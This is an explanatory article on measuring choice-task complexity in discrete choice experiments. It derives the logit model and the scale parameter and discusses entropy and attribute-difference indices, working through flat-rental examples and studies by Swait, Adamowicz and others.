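# Entropy and attribute-difference measures of choice-task complexity, and error variance that depends on them

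## Utility, random error and entropy

Choice-task complexity is the difficulty of a question that asks someone to pick one of several described options. Economists, marketing researchers and transport planners use such questions to learn how people trade one feature of a product or policy against another. A question is easy when one option is better in every respect. People answer less consistently when the options are about equally good, or good in different ways. Since the 1990s choice modellers have tried to measure this difficulty and include it in their statistical models of the answers. Many use entropy, a quantity from information theory, which they compute from the probability that people choose each option. Others count how many features differ between the options and measure how much and how unevenly they differ. Both kinds of measure usually enter the model through the variance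 of its random error.

### Two flats

Someone who is looking for a flat gets this question: which of the two would you rent?

| | Flat A | Flat B |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly rent | €900 | €1,100 |
| Size | 50 m² | 60 m² |
| Commute | 40 minutes | 20 minutes |

Suppose a question asks people to choose between flat A, which is cheaper, and flat B, which is larger and closer to work. The options in one question form a choice set, and rent, size and commute are their attributes. A researcher learns very little from one answer, so in a choice experiment the researcher gives a series of choice sets to each of perhaps a few hundred people. The researcher varies the attributes between sets according to a plan and estimates from the answers how much weight people give to each attribute. Respondents do not have to state directly what a shorter commute is worth in rent.

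These are stated choices, because the flats are hypothetical. Revealed choices are the ones people make in actual markets, such as signing a lease or taking a bus. *Choice Environment, Market Complexity and Consumer Behavior*, a 1999 University of Alberta staff paper by Swait and Adamowicz, analyses both kinds. Its revealed choices include households' yogurt purchases and how people in São Paulo travelled to work, and its stated choices include apartment rentals and sites for moose hunting. Most of the revealed data sets hold one choice per person, whereas the questionnaires generally gave each respondent 8 to 16 choice sets. Stated choices are also better for studying difficulty, because the researcher knows exactly which options the respondent rejected and could not work out how hard the choice was without them.

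### From utility to the logit formula

The standard account of such choices is random utility. Each option has a utility U for the person, and U is the sum of two parts:

U = V + ε

V is the systematic utility, the part explained by the attributes, usually as a weighted sum. Suppose the weights are −0.005 per euro of rent, 0.1 per square metre and −0.05 per minute of commute. Then V(A) = −4.5 + 5.0 − 2.0 = −1.5, and V(B) = −5.5 + 6.0 − 1.0 = −0.5. The error ε covers everything else that affects the answer, such as a feature the researcher left out, a passing mood or a misread figure. The person chooses the option with the higher U, which is B whenever ε(A) − ε(B) is smaller than V(B) − V(A), here 1. Adding the same amount to V for both flats doesn't change the choice, because only the difference in V matters.

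How often that happens depends on the distribution of the errors. The logit model assumes that the errors are independent across options and people, and that each error ε follows a Gumbel (extreme value) distribution, so it lies below x with probability exp(−exp(−μx)), where the positive number μ is the scale. As TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model* explains, the Gumbel curve closely approximates the normal one and gives a simple formula for the choice probabilities.

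The derivation is short. Hold the error of option i at some value e. Option i then wins if every rival j has an error below V(i) − V(j) + e, and because the errors are independent, the chance of this is the product of exp(−exp(−μ(V(i) − V(j) + e))) over all rivals. Next, average that product over all possible values of e, weighting each by its density. With the substitution t = exp(−μe) the average becomes the integral of exp(−tS) for t from zero to infinity, where S is the sum of exp(μ(V(j) − V(i))) over all J options, i itself included. The integral equals 1/S, and so

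P(i) = exp(μV(i)) / [exp(μV(1)) + … + exp(μV(J))]

With two options there is a quicker way. Germán Rodríguez points out in his notes on the model that the difference between two independent extreme value errors follows a logistic distribution, which gives

P(B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−μ(V(B) − V(A)))]

For the two flats and μ = 1, the result is 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 in 100 such answers favour flat B. The other 27 need not be mistakes, since the unexplained part can outweigh a difference of 1. R. Duncan Luce derived the same formula in 1959 from the axiom that the odds between two options should not depend on what else is in the choice set. Its use in econometrics goes back to McFadden's *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972).

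### The scale, and why nobody can observe it alone

The scale fixes how much the errors vary. Hess (2026), in *Nested logit*, gives the relation for an extreme value error:

error variance = π² / (6μ²)

At μ = 1 the variance is about 1.64. It is inversely proportional to μ², so doubling the scale halves the standard deviation of the error and cuts its variance to a quarter. The table shows the effect on the choice between the two flats, whose V differs by 1 throughout.

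| Scale μ | Error variance | Standard deviation | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.58 | 2.57 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1.64 | 1.28 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.88 |

Bierlaire's teaching note *Derivation of the logit model* gives the choice probabilities at the two extremes of the scale μ. As μ approaches zero, V stops affecting the choice and every option's probability approaches 1/J. As μ grows without limit, the probability of choosing the option with the highest V approaches 1. Choices are therefore erratic when the scale is low and become more consistent as it rises.

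μ appears in the formula only as a multiplier of V, which is itself a sum of weights times attributes, so a researcher can estimate only the product of μ and each weight. If all three weights were twice as large as above, the flats would differ by 2 instead of 1, and at μ = 1 the probability of B would be 0.88. Keeping the original weights and halving the standard deviation of the error, which makes μ equal to 2, gives the same probability. The same holds for every other choice set. No amount of data from one set of choices can therefore distinguish people who care twice as much about every attribute from people with the original weights whose errors have half the standard deviation.

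Researchers usually set μ to 1 by convention and read each estimated weight as the product of μ and the true weight. Bierlaire warns that the scale still exists even though the data cannot identify it. The same problem arises outside transport and marketing. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model with Parametric Multivariate Utility* (2026), on models of paired comparisons, treats the noise parameter as fixed because multiplying the weights and the noise by the same factor does not change the distribution of responses.

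Ratios of weights avoid this problem because μ cancels. In the example, the commute weight divided by the rent weight is −0.05 / −0.005 = 10, so a minute less of commuting is worth €10 of monthly rent. An extra square metre is worth €20. Doubling all the weights changes neither value. Hess (2026), in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*, makes the same point with travel time and travel cost. A factor that multiplies every weight changes how strongly people respond, but it cancels out of every such money value.

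This matters when comparing two groups. Suppose one sample yields the weights above and another yields −0.0025, 0.05 and −0.025, exactly half. People in the second sample may care less about rent, space and travel, or they may have the same tastes but errors with twice the standard deviation, perhaps because their questionnaire was longer or more confusing. In a 1993 article on the scale parameter, Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere therefore advised checking whether one set of weights is simply a multiple of the other before reading a difference in weights as a difference in taste. A change of scale could not explain a halving of the commute weight alone.

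The same reasoning opens a way to study difficulty. Nobody can estimate the overall level of the scale, but differences in scale between choice sets are another matter, provided that the weights stay the same from one set to the next. The researcher fixes the scale at some reference point and estimates how far it rises or falls as the sets get harder. In a heteroscedastic logit of this kind μ is no longer a constant but a function of a complexity measure C:

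P(i) = exp(μ(C)V(i)) / [exp(μ(C)V(1)) + … + exp(μ(C)V(J))]

The proviso about constant weights carries a lot of the load here. The model has no independent evidence for it.

In an ordinary linear regression, unequal error variances make the estimates less precise but don't bias them. Swait and Adamowicz stress that holding the scale constant in a logit model when it actually varies also biases the estimated weights, and more so when the variance depends on the same attributes that enter V. Variance that depends on a measure of difficulty computed from rent, size and commute necessarily depends on those attributes.

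### Entropy

A natural candidate for C is a summary of how undecided the choice probabilities are. Shannon entropy provides one. For a choice set with probabilities P(1) to P(J),

H = −[P(1) ln P(1) + … + P(J) ln P(J)]

where ln is the natural logarithm and an option with probability zero contributes nothing. If one option is certain to win, H is zero. If all J options are equally likely, H takes its highest possible value, ln J. Danthurebandara, Yu and Vandebroek, in *Effect of choice complexity on design efficiency in conjoint choice experiments*, illustrate this with games of chance: a fair coin has less entropy than a fair die, because the die has six equally likely outcomes and the coin has two.

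The flats give the basic arithmetic. Keep everything as before, with μ = 1, and vary only the rent of flat B.

| Rent of flat B | V(B) − V(A) | Probability of B | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1,300 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| €1,100 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| €700 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.19 |

For the middle row the sum is 0.731 × 0.313 + 0.269 × 1.313, or 0.229 + 0.353 = 0.582. At €1,300 the extra rent exactly cancels the extra space and the shorter commute, and entropy reaches ln 2, the maximum for two options. At €700 flat B is cheaper, larger and nearer, so the choice involves no trade-off. The first unit of difference in V lowers entropy by only 0.11, and the next two units lower it by 0.39.

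Entropy also depends on the number of options, but a larger set does not always have higher entropy. Four equally good flats have an entropy of ln 4 = 1.386, twice that of two equally good flats. But if one of the four has a utility 3 higher than each of the others, entropy falls to about 0.53, which is less than the 0.58 for the two original flats. Adding a third flat that nobody would take to a choice between two adds practically nothing. Swait and Adamowicz adopted entropy as an index of complexity because it combines several sources of difficulty in one figure.

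Entropy depends on the weights and scale used to turn rents and minutes into probabilities, not only on the printed question. With the original rents, the choice between the two flats has an entropy of 0.66 when μ = 0.5 and 0.37 when μ = 2. Entropy also does not reflect why two options are equally likely to be chosen. A choice between flat A and an identical copy has an entropy of 0.69, and so does a choice between flat A and the larger, nearer flat at €1,300, although hardly anyone would agonise over the identical pair.

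The logit curve is steepest where the choice probabilities are equal, so a small change in rent shifts the answers most in the sets with the highest entropy. Swait and Adamowicz note that pairs of nearly equal utility may reveal the most about people's preferences while demanding the most effort.

### Noise, or another way of deciding

If people answer high-entropy questions less consistently, there are two different explanations, and choice modellers still disagree about how much of the effect each accounts for.

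On one account, people give rent, size and commute the same weights when a question is harder, but apply them less accurately. Swait and Adamowicz explain this in terms of effort. With no effort, the options look alike and the person picks each with probability 1/J; with more effort, the person sees the differences more clearly. A harder question takes more effort to answer with the same accuracy, and people have limited effort to divide among all their decisions. In the formula, μ falls as questions get harder but the weights don't change, so a minute of commuting is worth €10 in easy and hard questions alike.

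On the other account, people change their decision rule, which is how they turn attributes into a choice. The weighted sum V is a compensatory rule, so a short commute can make up for a high rent. Someone faced with a difficult set may drop this rule and take the cheapest or nearest flat, or put off choosing. The €10 then applies only to the easy questions. Swait and Adamowicz acknowledge this possibility and expect consumers to fall back on simplifying rules of thumb beyond some degree of complexity, but their statistical model lets complexity act only through the random part of utility.

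A single choice set cannot separate random error from differences in decision rules. Suppose flat B rents for €1,300, so that V is the same for both flats, and half the population looks only at rent while the other half looks only at the commute. Half choose A and half choose B, as the logit formula predicts for people who weigh all three attributes and find the flats equal. Now suppose the rent of B falls to €1,200. If people weigh all three attributes, the share of B rises to 0.62 at μ = 1, or to 0.56 if the difficulty of the question has halved the scale. Among the rule-followers, the share stays at one half until the rent of B drops below €900, because A is still cheaper and B is still nearer. An analyst who saw only these two rents and assumed constant weights would attribute the lack of response to a scale close to zero, meaning very large random error, although nobody had answered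 at random.

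## Early links between hard choices and inconsistent answers (1980–1999)

The first accounts of hard choices, in the 1980s, dealt with effort and competence and did not modify the error term of choice models. Researchers began to estimate how error variance changes with difficulty only in the 1990s. By then they could draw on several theories, not all of which predicted that harder questions produce noisier answers.

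### The effort of comparing two options

Shugan (1980), in *The Cost of Thinking*, treated comparing products as work that takes effort from the consumer. Swait and Adamowicz describe his "confusion index" as an attempt to measure how much effort a choice requires. Conlon, Dellaert and van Soest (2001), in *Complexity and Accuracy in Consumer Choice*, explain the reasoning behind it. Someone comparing two options goes through their attributes in random order, considering how much each adds to the utility of either option. She stops once she can tell, with a level of confidence she fixed beforehand, which total is higher. The choice is hard if she has to go through many attributes.

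This is a sampling problem. The number of attributes she needs rises with the variance of the utility differences and falls as the average difference grows. In ordinary sampling theory, the number of draws needed is roughly proportional to the variance divided by the square of the mean. The flats from the previous section illustrate this if we add flat C, which costs €1,500, has 80 m² and is 20 minutes from work. With the same weights, V(C) is −0.5, the same as V(B). The table gives the utility difference from flat A for each attribute.

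| Compared with flat A | Rent | Size | Commute | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat B at €700 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| Flat B at €1,100 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| Flat C at €1,500 | −3 | +3 | +1 | 0.33 | 6.22 |

When flat B costs €700, every attribute favours it by the same amount, so one look is enough. Flat C beats flat A by the same total as flat B does at €1,100, but the variance is seven times as large because a much higher rent is traded off against much more space. The index can't be a literal count of looks, since anyone could read all three attributes, but it still ranks the questions by effort in a plausible order.

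Conlon and colleagues expressed the variance of the differences as the sum of the variances of the attribute utilities within each option, minus twice the covariance between the two options' attribute utilities. A high covariance means that both options are strong and weak on the same attributes, which makes them easier to compare. Entropy measures none of these parts. At μ = 1, it is the same 0.58 whether A is compared with the €1,100 flat B or with flat C.

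In Shugan's model, the consumer holds her confidence fixed and varies her effort. If she instead spent the same effort on every question, her answers to the hard ones would be less reliable. According to Conlon and colleagues, simulations by Eric Johnson and John Payne in 1985 showed that, at equal effort, accuracy fell as complexity rose. Whether real people's answers get worse therefore depends on how much extra effort they put into hard questions.

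### Competence and difficulty

The economist Ronald Heiner started from a different question in *The Origin of Predictable Behavior* (1983). He asked when a person does better by never taking a certain action at all. Langlois (1986), in *Coherence and Flexibility*, gives the condition. Let q be the probability that the moment is right for the action, r the probability that the person takes it when the moment is right, and w the probability that she takes it when the moment is wrong. Let g be the gain from a right use and l the loss from a wrong one. Keeping the action available pays if q·r·g exceeds (1 − q)·w·l, which rearranges to

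r/w > [(1 − q)/q] × (l/g)

The left side measures the person's reliability, and the right side is the minimum she needs.

Suppose a renter normally picks the cheaper flat and is deciding whether to allow exceptions. The more expensive flat is worth its price in one search out of five. Choosing it in those cases gains her the equivalent of €100 a month, and choosing it wrongly costs her €50 a month. Exceptions therefore benefit her on average only if she is more than 4 × 0.5 = 2 times as likely to choose the more expensive flat when it is worth its price as when it isn't. If those probabilities are 90% and 30%, the ratio is 3 and allowing exceptions gains her €6 a month on average. Harder comparisons might change them to 70% and 50%. The ratio then falls to 1.4, exceptions cost her €6 a month on average, and she does better to take the cheaper flat every time.

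Heiner concluded that behaviour becomes more regular as the gap between competence and difficulty widens. Yet Swait and Adamowicz cite him, along with later theorists, for the prediction that complex choices have a higher error variance. Both claims can hold if different people fall back on different rules. Each renter then becomes easier to predict, but a logit model fitted to the whole sample has a higher error variance, as with the rent-only and commute-only renters in the previous section.

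Langlois considers moderate volatility as well as the extremes. In his example, a person gains 3 for an action that matches the state of the world and nothing for one that doesn't, while a general-purpose action always yields 2. Trying to match is worthwhile only if she succeeds more than two-thirds of the time. In a stable world she repeats one action. She varies her actions when volatility is moderate and falls back on the general-purpose one when it is high. Her behaviour is therefore most varied at moderate volatility, although Langlois holds that her results never improve as volatility rises.

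### Ability to choose as a scale

De Palma, Myers and Papageorgiou (1994), in *Rational Choice under an Imperfect Ability to Choose*, linked limited competence much more closely to the logit formula. Their consumer can't compare all the ways of spending her income at once. She starts from her current allocation and moves step by step towards higher utility, making errors that are inversely proportional to her ability to choose. The authors compare the allocation where she settles with standard theory, which is the special case of perfect ability.

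Swait and Adamowicz quote the article's two limits for a choice among separate options. A person with no ability to choose picks every option with the same probability, however much the options differ in value, and a person with perfect ability always picks the best. These are the two extremes of the scale μ described earlier, so Swait and Adamowicz interpret μ as the ability to choose.

De Palma and colleagues concluded that differences in ability alone can lead people with identical tastes to make widely different choices. An analyst who ignored the scale could attribute these choices to differences in taste, as with the two samples in the previous section.

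The interpretation also affects conclusions about welfare. Under the usual random utility interpretation, a renter who takes flat A may have a good reason that the researcher can't see. If the error term instead reflects limited ability, she may have made a mistake that leaves her worse off. Both interpretations give the same choice probabilities, so choices alone cannot show which one is right.

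In this theory, ability is a characteristic of the person. Swait and Adamowicz extended it to hard questions by letting the same person's ability vary with the complexity of the question and the effort she puts into answering it.

### Effort that rises before it fails

Difficulty can also improve decisions, at least up to a point. Kevin Lane Keller and Richard Staelin proposed in 1987 that decision quality follows an inverted U as complexity increases. In Swait and Adamowicz's summary, people first respond to greater complexity by trying harder and deciding better, until their effectiveness begins to deteriorate. For example, a renter may concentrate more on a question with a real trade-off than on one with an obvious answer. James Bettman and colleagues similarly suggested in 1993 that harder choices may reveal more about preferences because respondents work harder on them.

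Langlois also describes a turning point, but in how varied behaviour is, and unlike Keller and Staelin he does not allow for results to improve as difficulty increases. If Keller and Staelin are right, the scale μ should rise with complexity over some range and then fall, and a model that lets μ only rise or only fall with complexity will be wrong. An experiment whose questions lie evenly on both sides of the peak could show no effect, while one with only difficult questions would show a steady decline. Two studies could then disagree about the sign of the effect even if neither had made an error.

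The comparison is complicated because the authors meant different things by complexity. Keller and Staelin focused on the quantity and average quality of information, whereas Shugan focused on trade-offs between attributes. Adding attributes to a question differs from making two flats harder to tell apart. Contu's doctoral thesis on choice experiments notes that researchers still have no common definition of task complexity. Critics also disputed whether the 1987 data showed information overload, and Keller and Staelin returned to the problem of measurement in *Assessing Biases in Measuring Decision Effectiveness and Information Overload* (1989). The inverted U is best treated as a hypothesis that later models had to allow for.

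### The first estimates

In *Decision Making When Choices Are Complex*, Mazzotta and Opaluch (1995) statistically tested Heiner's idea by examining what they called the C-D gap, the gap between decision makers' cognitive ability and the difficulty of their decisions. The article's library record lists Rhode Island, waste disposal and 1990 among its subjects, so the data probably come from the state's work on where to put a landfill. In *A landfill site evaluation model that includes public preferences regarding natural resources* (1993), Rhode Island residents chose between two landfill sites, each with its own natural resources and nearby communities. In *Evaluating impacts from noxious facilities*, Opaluch and co-authors used paired comparisons of this type to rank possible sites.

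Mazzotta and Opaluch let the variance in their choice model depend on the complexity of the question. Swait and Adamowicz call this a restricted form of their own later model and a rare empirical application in economics. The results strongly supported the existence of a gap, and noise increased with complexity. Mazzotta and Opaluch also found evidence that people used simplified decision rules (heuristics), and both their direct and their indirect methods suggested that people may mix strategies. Their study, one of the earliest to estimate complexity-dependent variance, therefore found evidence for both explanations of inconsistent answers, random error and a change of decision rule.

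They also concluded that complexity can matter for welfare analysis, the calculation of what a policy or other change is worth to people. In the flats example, this can happen if the true weights are the same in every question but μ is 1 in easy questions, where the flats differ only in rent and size, and 0.5 in hard ones, where the commute differs as well. A model with a constant scale fits one rent weight to both kinds of question, somewhere between −0.005 and −0.0025. The commute varies only in the hard questions, so its weight comes out near −0.025. The estimated value of a minute of commuting, which is the ratio of the two weights, is then between €5 and €10 a month, although every renter in the example values it at €10. The error arises because the scale cancels out of such ratios only if it is the same throughout the data.

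Dellaert, Brazell and Louviere (1999), in *The Effect of Attribute Variation on Consumer Choice Consistency*, measured consistency by the variance of the random error in utility. They predicted that consistency would decline if attribute differences grew while the average utility difference between the options stayed the same, as in the change from flat B at €1,100 to flat C. They tested this on prices in conjoint choice experiments, the marketing name for the kind of choice experiment described earlier. Consistency decreased as price differences grew and as the overall price level rose.

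The result for price differences is what Shugan's reasoning implies, and Dellaert and colleagues cite his article. The result for price level is harder to interpret. People may feel a €100 difference less at €1,500 than at €500, and a model with one constant weight per euro would then fit badly at high prices even if people chose just as carefully. Checking whether all the weights shrink together, as Swait and Louviere advised, would distinguish less careful choice from a diminishing response to money, which shrinks only the rent weight. The results also cover only price, and the question remained open for other attributes until after 2000, when researchers built measures of how unevenly all the attributes differ.

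Conlon and colleagues returned to Shugan's components. Their respondents chose from sets of 3, 4, 5 or 7 products with 3 or 7 attributes, and the model let the weights differ between people and the error variance differ between choice sets. Because error variances are not comparable between sets of different sizes, they instead used accuracy as the outcome, measured from 0 for random choice to 1 for always choosing the best option. Accuracy varied with the variance and covariance of the attribute utilities and with the utility difference. The numbers of products and attributes had no significant effect. They suggest that people notice immediately when a question is long and try harder, but do not adjust enough when the trade-offs are difficult.

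That would explain why long questions did so little harm here, and it fits the rising part of Keller and Staelin's curve. The finding on the utility difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because this accuracy measure rises with the difference even if the error variance never changes. With two options and a constant scale of 1, the measure is 0.46 for a difference of 1 and 0.91 for a difference of 3. The effects of variance and covariance don't follow from the logit formula in this way, so they are better evidence that difficult trade-offs lower the scale.

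## Entropy as an index of task complexity (1996–2001)

By the mid-1990s researchers had a list of things that make a choice hard, such as many options, trade-offs between attributes and a long run of earlier questions. To make error variance depend on difficulty, they had to turn that list into something that fits the logit formula. Swait and Adamowicz (1996), in *The Effect of Choice Environment and Task Demands on Consumer Behavior*, measured the complexity of each choice set with a single number, its entropy, and made the scale a function of it. Swait and Adamowicz (1997), in *Choice Task Complexity and Decision Strategy Selection*, used entropy to predict which decision rule people follow. In their 1999 staff paper they again made the scale a function of entropy, but computed entropy in a new way. Journal versions of the 1997 and 1999 papers came out in 2001, the 1997 one under the title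 *The Influence of Task Complexity on Consumer Choice*.

### The trouble with distance

An obvious alternative to entropy was to treat each option as a point, with its attributes as coordinates, and measure the distances between the points. For flat A (€900, 50 m², 40 minutes) and flat B (€1,100, 60 m², 20 minutes), the straight-line distance is the square root of 200² + 10² + 20², or about 201, and nearly all of it comes from the rent. If rent is in hundreds of euros, the distance is about 22 and most of it comes from the commute. Swait and Adamowicz rejected distance partly because attributes rarely share a unit, and partly because it may not reflect the number of options.

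They expected a large distance to indicate that one option dominates another, but it can also come from a trade-off. Flat B differs from flat A by €200, 10 m² and 20 minutes whether it costs €700 or €1,100, so the distance is the same. At €700 flat B is better in every respect, while at €1,100 it is worse on price. With the weights used so far, entropy is 0.19 at €700 and 0.58 at €1,100.

The model could instead include the number of options, the number of attributes and the distance as separate terms. Swait and Adamowicz objected in 1999 that this adds many parameters, that the terms would probably be correlated, and that a single measure is simpler.

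Entropy avoids the problem of units because the weights convert euros, square metres and minutes into utility before the options are compared. It rises with the number of equally good options. It also rises when attributes are negatively correlated, as when the larger flat costs more, because the advantages and drawbacks then cancel and the options are close in utility. The number of attributes affects entropy only through the options' total utilities. Adding an attribute that is the same for every flat therefore leaves entropy unchanged, although respondents have more to read.

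### From utility to choice probability

The model in the 1999 paper has four steps. The researcher computes the following for every choice set:

1. Q(i) = exp(V(i)) / [exp(V(1)) + … + exp(V(J))]
2. H = −[Q(1) ln Q(1) + … + Q(J) ln Q(J)]
3. μ = exp(θ1·H + θ2·H²)
4. P(i) = exp(μV(i)) / [exp(μV(1)) + … + exp(μV(J))]

Q is the ordinary logit probability at a scale of 1, and H is its entropy. Swait and Adamowicz assume that decision makers know their own tastes, so they use the respondents' weights to define difficulty. P is the probability of the observed answers, after difficulty has affected the noise. Computing H from Q rather than P also avoids circularity, because P depends on μ, which depends on H.

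The researcher estimates θ1 and θ2 together with the weights. The exponential function in step 3 keeps the scale positive. If θ1 and θ2 are both zero, μ is 1 everywhere and the model is the ordinary logit. A set with zero entropy always has a scale of 1, which gives the heteroscedastic logit the reference point it needs.

Step 4 works because all the options in a set share one scale. Multiplying every utility in the set by μ does not change which one is highest, and the multiplied errors have a scale of 1. The ordinary formula therefore applies to μV.

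This example adds flat C (€1,500, 80 m², 20 minutes) to flats A and B and uses θ1 = 2 and θ2 = −3. These values are invented but have the signs that Swait and Adamowicz expected in 1996.

| | V | exp(V) | Q | exp(μV) | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | −1.5 | 0.223 | 0.155 | 0.598 | 0.262 |
| Flat B | −0.5 | 0.607 | 0.422 | 0.842 | 0.369 |
| Flat C | −0.5 | 0.607 | 0.422 | 0.842 | 0.369 |

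The Q column gives H = 0.155 × 1.862 + 2 × 0.422 × 0.862 = 1.017, close to the maximum of ln 3 = 1.099. The exponent in step 3 is 2 × 1.017 − 3 × 1.035 = −1.07, so μ is 0.34. The ordinary logit predicts that 16% of people will take flat A, the least attractive of the three. Accounting for the difficulty of the question raises the prediction to 26%.

The squared term allows the scale to change direction once, at H = −θ1/(2θ2). In the example, the scale peaks at an entropy of 0.33 and then falls. In 1996, Swait and Adamowicz expected such a peak, in line with Keller and Staelin's inverted U.

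In 1999 Swait and Adamowicz expected the opposite signs, so that the scale first falls and then recovers as entropy rises. They again cite the inverted U, but a rise in effort followed by a decline implies the 1996 signs. They also argue separately for the recovery: when options are almost equal in utility, respondents perceive them as almost equal, so the error variance falls. The formula gives this argument little support, because near a tie people split almost evenly whatever the scale. If flat B leads by 0.2 in utility, halving the scale from 1 to 0.5 only lowers its share from 55% to 52%, whereas at a lead of 1 the share drops from 73% to 62%. Answers to the closest questions therefore contain little information about the scale, and the shape of the curve at the top of the entropy range depends heavily on the choice of a quadratic.

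The theory also makes the scale depend on effort, but the statistical model leaves effort out because researchers cannot observe it directly. θ1 and θ2 therefore combine the effect of a harder question with the effect of any extra effort people put into it.

### Which weights to use

Step 1 requires weights for the attributes, which the researcher doesn't know before the survey. The 1997 paper lists four ways to get them: give every attribute the same weight, set the weights from experience and economic theory, borrow estimates from a similar study, or run a first survey to estimate them. Swait and Adamowicz chose equal weights with the expected signs, so that a high price counts against an option and high quality counts for it. They call this a flat prior. It leaves out interactions between attributes and is the same for every respondent.

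They defend it by citing the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who found in 1979 that equal weights predict a numerical outcome from standardised variables about as well as the best-fitting weights do. But entropy depends on the size of the weights as well as on their proportions. If the researcher recodes each attribute of the three flats from 0 for the worst level on offer to 1 for the best, and gives each a weight of 1, flat A scores 1 and the other two score 2 each, which gives an entropy of 1.02. If the codes run from −1 to 1 instead, the differences between the scores double and entropy falls to 0.89, although the flats and the respondents are the same.

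Swait and Adamowicz answer that the flat prior is meant only to describe the demands of the task, not how consumers think. They also tested whether better weights would help. They estimated the tastes with a flat prior, used the estimates as new weights for computing entropy, and repeated this until the results settled. In 1997 they reported that, in the two data sets they tried, this improved the log likelihood, a measure of model fit, by 0.1% and 0.2%. They considered these gains very small and kept the flat prior.

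However, adding entropy and cumulative entropy to the ordinary logit improved the log likelihood by less than 0.13% in five of the 1996 paper's six data sets. The choice of weights may therefore matter about as much to the fit as including complexity at all. A small gain in fit also doesn't show that θ1 and θ2 stayed the same.

In 1999 the authors dropped the flat prior and computed Q from the weights in V. The researcher then needs no arbitrary coding, and the index describes difficulty for people with the estimated tastes. But complexity now depends on the preferences that the model is meant to measure. Under a flat prior, the researcher can calculate H for each choice set before seeing any answers, but with the model's own weights, H changes whenever the estimates change. An error in the weight of the commute then alters both the utility of each flat and the supposed difficulty of each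 question.

Both versions also use one set of weights for the whole sample. A renter who cares only about rent has an easy choice between flats at €900 and €1,100, even if the average respondent values them almost equally. Swait and Adamowicz acknowledge that some of what they attribute to scale might be taste heterogeneity.

### Cumulative entropy

A respondent who answers 16 questions may get better at them or get tired. Counting the questions is the simplest way to include this in a model, but it treats easy and hard ones alike. Swait and Adamowicz used cumulative entropy instead, the sum of the entropies of all the choice sets that the respondent has already answered:

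ψ(r) = H(1) + … + H(r − 1), with ψ(1) = 0

If a respondent first compares flats A and B at €1,100, then chooses among A, B and C, and then compares A with B at €700, cumulative entropy is 0 before the first question, 0.58 before the second, 1.60 before the third and 1.79 before the fourth. If the answers are independent, this sum is the joint entropy of the answers so far.

The scale in the 1996 model then has two more terms:

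μ = exp(θ1·H + θ2·H² + θ3·ψ + θ4·ψ²)

The authors expected respondents to learn at first, then perform steadily, and eventually tire, which would make θ3 positive and θ4 negative. The data might show only learning if the questionnaire is short, or mostly fatigue if it is tiring. The two terms capture the net effect, so a flat curve could mean either that neither learning nor fatigue occurred or that they cancelled out.

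Cumulative entropy differs from a count of questions only if some respondents get harder series than others, or get the hard questions at different points. In the 1997 paper's orange juice experiment, the researchers divided the questions into eight versions, and cumulative entropy rose at about the same rate in all of them. Such data make it difficult to separate the effort of answering hard questions from the number of questions. The 1999 model omits cumulative entropy.

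### A price change acts twice

Rent enters both the utility of a flat and the difficulty of the question, so a change in rent affects choices in two ways. If x is any attribute and a prime marks a derivative with respect to x, the change in the probability of option i is

P′(i) = μP(i)[V′(i) − ΣP(j)V′(j)] + μ′P(i)[V(i) − ΣP(j)V(j)]

where Σ adds up over all the options in the set. The first term is the direct effect, which the ordinary logit has too. The second is the indirect effect through the scale, and it is positive if the scale rises and option i is better than average, or if the scale falls and the option is worse than average.

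Swait and Adamowicz illustrate this with a price increase that makes products more similar. The product whose price rose loses customers because it costs more, and it may lose more because the choice has become harder. They write that if a price increase makes the choice easier, that could partly offset the direct loss.

The table shows a choice between flats A and B as the rent of B changes, again with θ1 = 2 and θ2 = −3.

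| Rent of flat B | V(B) − V(A) | Entropy | Scale μ | Probability of B | Ordinary logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €1,300 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| €1,200 | 0.5 | 0.66 | 1.01 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| €1,100 | 1 | 0.58 | 1.16 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| €900 | 2 | 0.37 | 1.39 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| €700 | 3 | 0.19 | 1.31 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

When the rent rises from €1,100 to €1,200, flat B's share falls from 76% to 62%. If the scale had stayed at 1.16, the share would have fallen only to 64%, so about 2 of the 14 points come from the added difficulty, which is the extra loss that Swait and Adamowicz describe.

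The offset is harder to produce. With the model's own weights, a higher price makes the choice easier only if the option was already worse than average, because the increase then widens the gap. If the scale falls with entropy, it rises in this case, which further reduces the option's share. The indirect effect therefore adds to the direct one whether the increase makes the choice harder or easier, unless the option lies between the average weighted by Q and the average weighted by P.

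An offset requires a range in which the scale rises with entropy, and in the example this range lies below an entropy of 0.33. When the rent of B rises from €700 to €800, its share falls from 98.1% to 96.9%, while a fixed scale would give 96.4%. Under a flat prior, the offset can also occur in the way the authors describe, because an option can be below average on the index but above average for the respondents.

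Swait and Adamowicz add that the analyst can define all utilities as positive, so that the sign of μ′ largely determines whether the model is more or less sensitive to an attribute than the ordinary logit. This doesn't follow, because the second bracket contains the difference between V(i) and the average, and adding a constant to every utility doesn't change that difference.

In marketing, Conlon and colleagues argue from the same mechanism that a brand which consistently beats its rivals on many attributes receives a "double bonus", because consumers find it more attractive and also choose it more accurately. Unlike entropy, which reflects only the totals, their measures of complexity take the pattern of attributes into account.

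### Two options and one response curve

With two options and the model's own weights, Q, H and μ depend only on the difference in utility, so P does too. In each row of the table, entropy and scale are intermediate steps in calculating the probability from the utility difference. The model amounts to a curve that relates the difference in V to the probability of choosing B.

An ordinary random utility model with the same error variance in every question can reproduce this curve exactly, as long as the probability of B always rises with its lead. The analyst only has to replace the Gumbel distribution with errors whose difference follows the new curve. When two-option data yield values of θ1 and θ2 that differ clearly from zero, hard questions may have changed the error variance or the errors may not follow a Gumbel distribution, and the choices fit both explanations equally well.

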